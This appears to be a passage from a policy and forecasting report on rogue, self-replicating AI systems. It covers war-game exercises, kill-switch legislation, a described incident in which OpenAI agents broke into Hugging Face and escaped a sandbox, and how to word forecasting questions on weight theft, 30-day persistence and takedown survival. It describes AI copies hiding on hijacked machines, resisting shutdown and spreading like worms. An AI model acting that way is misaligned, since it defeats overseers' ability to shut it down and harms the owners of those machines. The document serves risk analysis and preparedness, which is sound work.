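A participant in another exercise, held in Washington and based on the fictional scenario AI 2027, described a worse outcome. The AI openly went rogue, and the players had its servers unplugged internationally. This took a few months, by which time a highly capable copy was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that they had lost. They had also turned off the other AI systems that might have helped them find the copy.

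Neither exercise is evidence of how likely such an outcome is. The designers decided how capable the AI was and how far it had spread, and in Washington the defeat was the players' own prediction. RAND's players said an effective response might be nearly impossible, but they were reacting to a scenario in which the agents were already everywhere. Four sessions with people chosen partly for their interest in AI also can't establish what a real government would do. Such games are better at exposing practical gaps, such as a missing list of systems to disconnect, because those gaps exist whether or not the scenario is realistic.

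An earlier RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found similar gaps without using a game. It found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommended that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly, and that governments consider mandatory incident reporting. OpenAI's 30-minute rule now provides a threshold within one company, but governments have no equivalent rule for when to act.

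### Who can order a shutdown

The US Commerce Department has already used existing export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. Those controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so they are poorly suited to stopping a system that is misbehaving in the United States. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu said that no law guarantees that developers can shut their systems down.

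In July, Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to change this. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after an incident. Qualifying incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and interference with a shutdown order. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", which can be as little as a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime, and defying an order could cost it $20 million a day.

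The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million pays for about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Anthropic trained many of its 2026 models with considerably fewer than 10<sup>26</sup>, so some capable models might fall below the cost threshold unless the department changed the definition, as the bill would allow. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, even though the Hugging Face breach began in a test of an unreleased model.

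More importantly, the bill gives orders to companies, so it can't reach a self-replicating system that no company runs.

On 26 November the bill was still in committee. Another bill, by the Republican senator John Kennedy, would leave control of the kill switch with the companies, but his colleague Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track it in September, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul worried that such a broad rule would cover ordinary medical software. The Frontier Act would instead let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers in 2027, but President Trump threatened to veto their legislation, according to Giella's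 *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026).

Even a strong American law would apply only within the United States, but many of the infected devices and much of the equipment that carries internet traffic would be abroad. Gruetzemacher concludes that no country could manage a major incident of this kind without either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. The framework recommends agreeing in advance on how several countries would shut systems down at the same time.

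All four groups in RAND's exercises wanted a back channel to China for such a crisis. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that in September the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The channel could help most with attribution, because each government could tell the other that an attack wasn't its own and share technical evidence. The other government would still have to believe the denial, and a government that had lost control of its own system might be reluctant to admit that. The channel also doesn't oblige either country to shut anything down, and copies could be running in many other countries.

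## Forecasting questions on timing and impact

Quarantine services, backup power and shutdown agreements take years to prepare, so governments have to decide on them before they know whether a self-replicating system will ever spread. Forecasts can help, but only if they are worded so that someone can later check them. Otherwise nobody can learn which forecasters and methods to trust.

### What makes a question answerable

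A usable forecasting question has a defined event, a deadline, a source that will settle it and rules for borderline cases. "Will AI escape?" has none of these. In July 2026, people who agreed on all the facts would have answered it differently, depending on whether they took "escape" to mean that a model got past a barrier or that its weights were copied to outside machines. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) wrote that the company's technology had "escaped a sandbox". The OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), an entry in a public list of AI incidents, describes a system that "escaped containment". But OpenAI reported no copying of its models' weights to outside machines.

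A better version is "Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will a closed model copy its complete weights to a computer outside its developer's control, without any person authorising the transfer?" The developer or a national cybersecurity agency would have to confirm the event by 30 June 2028. Rented servers would count as under the developer's control if the developer could switch them off. Copying another model's weights would not count, nor would a test in which researchers set up the target.

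Under these rules, the July incident clearly does not qualify unless new evidence appears. In September, 14 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 7% chance that someone would confirm before 2027 that the agents had taken OpenAI weights.

Question writers need to choose the source that settles a question as carefully as they define the event. The OECD entry, which has an AI-written summary, dates the break-in to 22 July, 11 days after the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. A question on whether the break-in would happen by 15 July would have been wrongly settled as "no" if it relied on that entry alone.

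Some questions rely on one person's judgement. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, *(AI virus) When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against user intent?* resolves when its author finds the evidence "compelling (to me)". Bettors have to forecast the author's opinion as well as the event. Manifold's *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?* was much clearer because it required a chain of three computers, with the AI software on each one installing AI software on the next against the owner's will. It resolved as no.

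Many public predictions can't be scored. For example, *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* (Lemmer-Webber, March 2026) gives no date by which its prediction would be wrong. Any question about "the first AI worm" would also need a rule for cases like one the post describes, in which an attacker tampered with the software package cline so that it installed OpenClaw on about 4,000 users' machines. Lemmer-Webber didn't consider this quite a worm, but another judge might have.

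A forecasting question's result can depend on its rules for borderline cases. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government issued its directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

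People can interpret even a carefully worded question differently. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, worked with the institute to define a threefold acceleration in AI progress, but participants' written reasons suggested that some had understood it differently. Definitions can also move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

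### Five questions and the decisions they inform

The thresholds and dates below are illustrative, and a government could change them to suit its own decision.

| Question | What would settle it | Decision it would inform |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 July 2027, will an open-weight model score at least 78.0% on ExploitBench, the score Zhipu reported for Mythos 5? | A result from AISI, CAISI or Epoch AI, published by 30 September 2027 | How quickly organisations must install security fixes |
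| Before 1 January 2028, will anyone confirm the theft of a closed frontier model's complete weights? | A statement by the developer, a government or a court | How much to spend on protecting weights |
| Before 1 January 2028, will a self-replicating AI system persist for 30 days on machines without their owners' consent? | A report by a national cybersecurity agency or two independent security companies, by 30 June 2028 | Whether to pay internet providers to prepare quarantine |
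| If a coordinated takedown of such a system takes place before 1 January 2029, will the number of copies 90 days later be at least 10% of the number just before? | Counts by one organisation using one method | Whether to rely on takedowns or prepare broader measures |
| Before 1 January 2029, will a single attack by an AI agent running on an open-weight model cause at least $1 billion in damage? | Attribution and a damage estimate from a government, court or official inquiry, by 31 December 2029 | Rules on release, liability and insurance |

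For the question on matching Mythos 5, the weights must be available to download by the deadline. An announcement isn't enough, since Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 two weeks before publishing it. Modified versions count because attackers can use them too. If none of the three organisations tests a plausible candidate in time, the question should be void, because the model's ability would be unknown. For general ability, Epoch AI's index would be a suitable test, as it scores open-weight and closed models on one scale. However, models with similar general scores can differ widely in hacking ability.

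The theft question follows an earlier Manifold market on whether a leading AI company will report a theft of weights before 2027. That market covers only Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the company itself has to disclose a cyberattack. It therefore excludes thefts that only a government reveals, and arguably thefts by an employee who carries the weights out on a disk. The version above would include both and would fix the list of developers in advance. It would exclude distillation and stolen logins. It would count thefts that are several years old, since news of them would still change what a government should assume its rivals have.

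The question measures only confirmed thefts. If a theft has a 40% chance of happening and a 30% chance of becoming public in time if it does, the right forecast is 12%. A security chief who mistook the 12% for the risk of theft would spend too little on security.

The best starting point for forecasting persistence is a Metaculus question on whether an AI system will spread itself across the internet like a virus before 2030. Its criteria, as reproduced on Manifold, require an AI system to replicate itself onto at least 50 devices. At least ten must have a different owner from the rest, and at least one copy must have made another copy. A person may release the system but not steer its replication afterwards.

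The Metaculus question sets no minimum duration, so 50 machines infected for an hour would be enough. The 30-day version would require at least 50 working copies throughout, though not necessarily the same ones. Each copy would have to run its own weights on hijacked machines, so a system that split each copy across 15 TV boxes would need 750 boxes. Agents that depend on a commercial model should have a separate question, because an AI company can cut them off.

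The July incident would fail this test too. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* counts about 1,200 agents in total, but most stopped in the early hours of 12 July, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

The takedown question is conditional, so it becomes void if no takedown happens. Copies made after the takedown have to count, because the question concerns the size of the whole population. Infected machines that no longer run a working copy should not count. The 90 days are meant to catch a slow recovery. If the population doubles every five days, with no further removal and enough devices, a single surviving copy could grow to about 131,000 in 85 days.

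The damage question needs rules about which losses count and what the AI must have done. Ransoms, repairs and lost business would count, but a fall in a company's share price would not. All the victims of one worm would count as one attack. An AI agent would have to carry out the break-in, so an attack in which AI only wrote the emails would not qualify. The FBI's total for cyber-enabled crime, nearly $21 billion in losses in 2025 according to the Forecasting Research Institute, can't settle the question because it doesn't separate out attacks by AI agents.

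Sarma and colleagues point out that an official can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular action would change it. A panel could help by estimating the chance of 30-day persistence twice, once assuming large internet providers have quarantine ready and once assuming they don't. If the answers were 8% and 12%, the estimated benefit of having quarantine ready would be four percentage points, which the official could weigh against the cost.

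### Ways of arriving at a probability

Trend extrapolation suits the ExploitBench question best, because test scores are frequent and numerical. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and found that forecasters badly underestimated scores on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. Some hadn't extended the existing trend, and many thought developers would be reluctant to report high scores. They overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, with a median forecast of 88% against an actual 81%. Extrapolation can also fail, as it did when Dborin extended a line to show open-weight models catching up on 3 December 2026. It is also of little use for forecasting theft, which has no series of past values to extend.

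A reference class is a set of similar past events whose frequency serves as a starting estimate. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) models how AI could help attackers develop data-damaging worms similar to WannaCry and NotPetya, which both spread in 2017. The estimate depends heavily on the class and period chosen. If only those two worms count, the rate is 0.2 a year since the start of 2017, but 0.05 a year since 1988, when the first well-known internet worm appeared. Botnets are the obvious class for estimating survival after a takedown, and their record is mixed. Kimwolf was back within about two months, while Sality's operator lost the whole network.

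Expert panels can consider evidence that has no trend or precedent, but their knowledge may be out of date. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median respondent did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. The researchers then tested this and found that models had already matched such a team.

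Prediction markets and crowd-forecasting sites can respond to news within hours, whereas a panel may meet once a year. Their weakness on proliferation is a lack of participants. A Manifold market on whether a Russian actor will be publicly blamed for a theft of frontier weights before 2030 stood at 50% with three traders, too few for the figure to mean much. Sites can also close, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative has. It attracted 67 forecasters to its question *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), which covered critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. Their combined forecast was 15% in early 2026.

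Scenarios describe one possible course of events in detail. *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline* is a variation on *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In the variation, somebody publishes a model capable of replicating itself in mid-2026, and some users tell it to do so. About 100,000 uncontrolled copies are running by November, most of them trying to earn money, and the number reaches about a million by early 2027.

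November has passed without public evidence of even one such population, so the scenario was too early, at least about visible populations. It may still be right about the mechanism, which is that people deliberately launch copies of an open-weight model. Scenarios are good at suggesting such mechanisms. But each added detail makes a story less likely to come true, while often making it more convincing, so a scenario's dates aren't probabilities.

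Nobody can yet say which method is best calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Sarma and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of forecasts whose outcomes are known. A handful of these wouldn't be enough. Even if 70% is exactly right for each of 20 unrelated events, there is a 23% chance that 12 or fewer will happen, and 12 out of 20 would suggest the forecaster should have said 60%.

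### Chains of conditional steps

For an event with no precedent, a forecaster can break the path to it into steps. A "yes" on 30-day persistence might require that:

- somebody publishes a small model that can manage the whole copying cycle
- somebody releases it
- it finds enough vulnerable machines
- it outpaces removal for 30 days
- investigators document all this in time.

If each step has a 70% chance and the steps are independent, the chance of all five is

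0.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.17, or 17%.

The steps are unlikely to be independent, because one advance could make all of them likelier. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a breakthrough in small models. With it each step has a 90% chance, and without it 50%, so the average is still 70%. The chance of all five is now

0.5 × 0.9<sup>5</sup> + 0.5 × 0.5<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.31, or 31%.

In the extreme case, where the steps all succeed or fail together, the combined probability is 70%. Steps can also work against each other. For example, a system that spreads quickly is easier to notice, which may bring a faster response.

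The remedy is to estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the right probability for the whole chain, whether or not the steps are independent. People often forget the assumption and give each step the probability it would have today, which makes the product too low if the steps tend to happen together. A chain also covers only one route, so if a system could persist another way, such as by paying for rented servers, that route needs a separate chain.

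An automated forecast by FutureSearch uses a short chain of probabilities to estimate whether an open-weight model will lead a major ranking of AI models for at least 25% of the days in 2027. FutureSearch gave a 35% to 45% chance that an open-weight model takes first place at all, and a 13% chance that one takes it and holds it long enough. Together these imply roughly a one-in-three chance of keeping the lead for 91 days after gaining it. That estimate is easier to challenge than the 13% because one can compare it with the roughly seven weeks that a leading model typically stays on top.

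### Why a clean record says little

Limacher (2026) wrote in *AI Worms* in July that no AI worms had been documented outside laboratories, and no public report has documented one since. The Fudan group announced its first laboratory copies in December 2024, so the record since then covers two years and is only partly reassuring.

If outbreaks happen at random at a constant average rate of λ a year, the chance of none in two years is e<sup>−2λ</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives

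λ = ln 20 / 2 ≈ 1.5 a year.

Two years without an outbreak are therefore compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate of up to 1.5 outbreaks a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the next year is 1 − e<sup>−1.5</sup>, or 78%. The best estimate is much lower than this upper limit. Laplace's rule of succession, a common rule of thumb, puts the chance of a first outbreak in the next year at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* years without one, which is 25% after two years. Ten years without an outbreak would lower the upper limit on the rate to 0.3 a year and Laplace's estimate to 8%.

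Both calculations assume that the future will resemble the past, but AI systems have become far better at replication over those two years. If the rate of outbreaks doubles every six months as capability rises, the two years provide only as much evidence as about eight months at today's level of capability, and the upper limit on today's rate rises to 4.4 a year. Undetected outbreaks also weaken the evidence. If investigators would notice only half of all outbreaks, the upper limit under a constant rate doubles to three a year.

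No incident of this sort had been recorded before the Hugging Face breach. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the ability shown in the attack, which used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities, should not have surprised anyone. Expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already suggested that frontier models could do it. Before July, a forecaster would have done better to consult those assessments and benchmarks than to count past incidents.

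### Published forecasts

Few forecasts are closely relevant to proliferation, and several of them are old. The highest figure, 82%, comes from a market page that copies the Metaculus self-replication question. For Manifold, the table counts traders as forecasters.

| Event | Source | Forecast | Forecasters | Date of forecast | Deadline or result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system replicates onto at least 50 devices | Manifold | 82% | 18 | April 2025 | Before 2030 |
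| First model capable of autonomous self-replication | Metaculus | 5 November 2026 | 2 | February 2025 | Question closes in 2065 |
| The same event | Metaculus | 13 May 2026 | 3 | July 2025 | Question closes in 2065 |
| The testing group ARC finds that GPT-5 can replicate autonomously | Metaculus | 1.8% | 106 | December 2024 | 1 January 2026 |
| A major cyberattack or worm makes important use of language models | Metaculus | 35% | 32 | Before resolution | No by 30 September 2024 |
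| The weights of Meta's OPT-175B become public through a leak or hack | Metaculus | 1% | 57 | Before resolution | No by 2023 |
| One of four companies discloses a theft of weights | Manifold | 41% | 36 | May 2026 | Before 2027 |
| An open-weight model leads a major ranking for 25% of days | FutureSearch | 13% | Automated | Mid-2026 | End of 2027 |

The 82% comes from only 18 traders and predates the 2026 laboratory tests, so it deserves little weight. Metaculus had no forecasts on its original question in January 2025. The first date forecast comes from two people. The second comes from three and is six months earlier, a shift that could reflect a single person joining.

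The question that drew the most forecasters received one of the lowest probabilities, 1.8%, but it was very narrow. It required ARC to find that GPT-5 was capable of self-replication. A forecaster could consistently give that 1.8% and still expect some model to have this capability in 2026. ARC's testing team had also become a separate organisation, METR, long before GPT-5 came out.

The comments under the Manifold market on theft are more useful than its price. One automated trader put the chance at about 25%, because attackers would have to succeed and take weights, not just code or data, and the company would have to disclose the theft. It also pointed out that *AI 2027*'s security analysis put a successful Chinese theft in early 2027, just after the market's deadline. That analysis, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), estimates how well the leading American and Chinese developers protect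 their weights. Another automated trader estimated 18% and noted that Anthropic had disclosed unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April but said that nobody had stolen the weights.

Metaculus also has a broader question on whether anyone will steal or leak a frontier developer's weights before 2030. It had six forecasters in late 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have asked its panel about self-replication, weight theft or open-weight models matching closed ones. None of these bodies seems to have published a forecast of 30-day persistence or of survival after a takedown, the two figures a government would most need to plan its response to an outbreak.

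### Whether models behind the frontier can do great harm

Forecasts of when open-weight models will reach a given level matter less if a model behind the frontier can't do much damage. Andrew Dickson (2025), in an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticised *AI 2027* for assuming something like this. Dickson points out that the scenario is almost entirely about a few leading companies and governments, and gives open models no role.

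Dickson argues that a lag of about a year, the figure used in the essay, doesn't make open models safe. Far more people can use them, including some who would remove every safeguard or deliberately let an agent act without restrictions. Dickson asks why the characters in the scenario fear losing control of a model in 2027, yet nobody worries in 2028, when the public could have one just as capable. A slowdown at the leading companies might make things worse, because it would delay strong defensive AI while dangerous open models kept spreading.

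Kokotajlo replied that open-weight models would not be good enough before 2028 to build a "super virus" on their own, and that few groups want one. Proof that something like ten groups wanted such a weapon and lacked only the expertise AI could supply would change this view. From 2028, in the scenario, an "army of superintelligences" would be working for governments and companies. It would probably discover terrorists using an older model, and if they released something, it would be able to limit the damage. Kokotajlo said twice that this was not a confident view.

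In *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (2026), Dickson answered that such protection would amount to worldwide surveillance of open-model users, set up within about two years. *AI 2027* doesn't mention it, few AI leaders would defend it publicly, and no country could impose it on all the others. Dickson also argued that events were already happening in the wrong order, because models had begun to offer some help with biological weapons before there was an army of superintelligences to stop anyone using it.

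Whether defenders can contain an attacker depends mainly on how fast frontier AI improves, as Kokotajlo acknowledged. If a year's lead is the difference between a skilled human and a superintelligence, defenders with the newer model could plausibly contain an attacker with the older one. If progress is slower, the attacker's model is only somewhat worse, and the defenders' better model doesn't help protect a TV box that nobody will ever patch. Kokotajlo's reply is also weakest for the years before superintelligence, when it depends on open models being too weak and attackers too few.

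Older models are already capable enough to do harm in hacking. CrowdStrike found that they were good enough for many criminal groups, and the experts Live Science consulted worried more about criminals automating known techniques than about AI acting on its own. This supports Dickson on ordinary damage, but it doesn't show that an older model could cause a catastrophe, which was Kokotajlo's subject.

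A lagging model could matter most in biology, because a pathogen needs to succeed only once. The median expert in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk* put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several specified abilities. Over ten years, those rates compound to about 3% and 14%. AI has already passed the virology threshold that the experts didn't expect it to reach until after 2030, but that is only one of the specified abilities, so the higher rate may not apply yet. The estimate covers AI in general and doesn't isolate the risk that open-weight models would add.

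Forecasters disagree widely about large-scale harm from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly 16% by 2031. In October 2025, Metaculus showed a 40% chance that an AI malfunction will cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032. That probability is more than twice as large, even though the thresholds are much higher and the deadline is about the same. Different definitions can't easily explain the gap, since "malfunction" is if anything narrower than "AI-driven", so at least one of the two groups is badly wrong about how soon AI will do serious harm.
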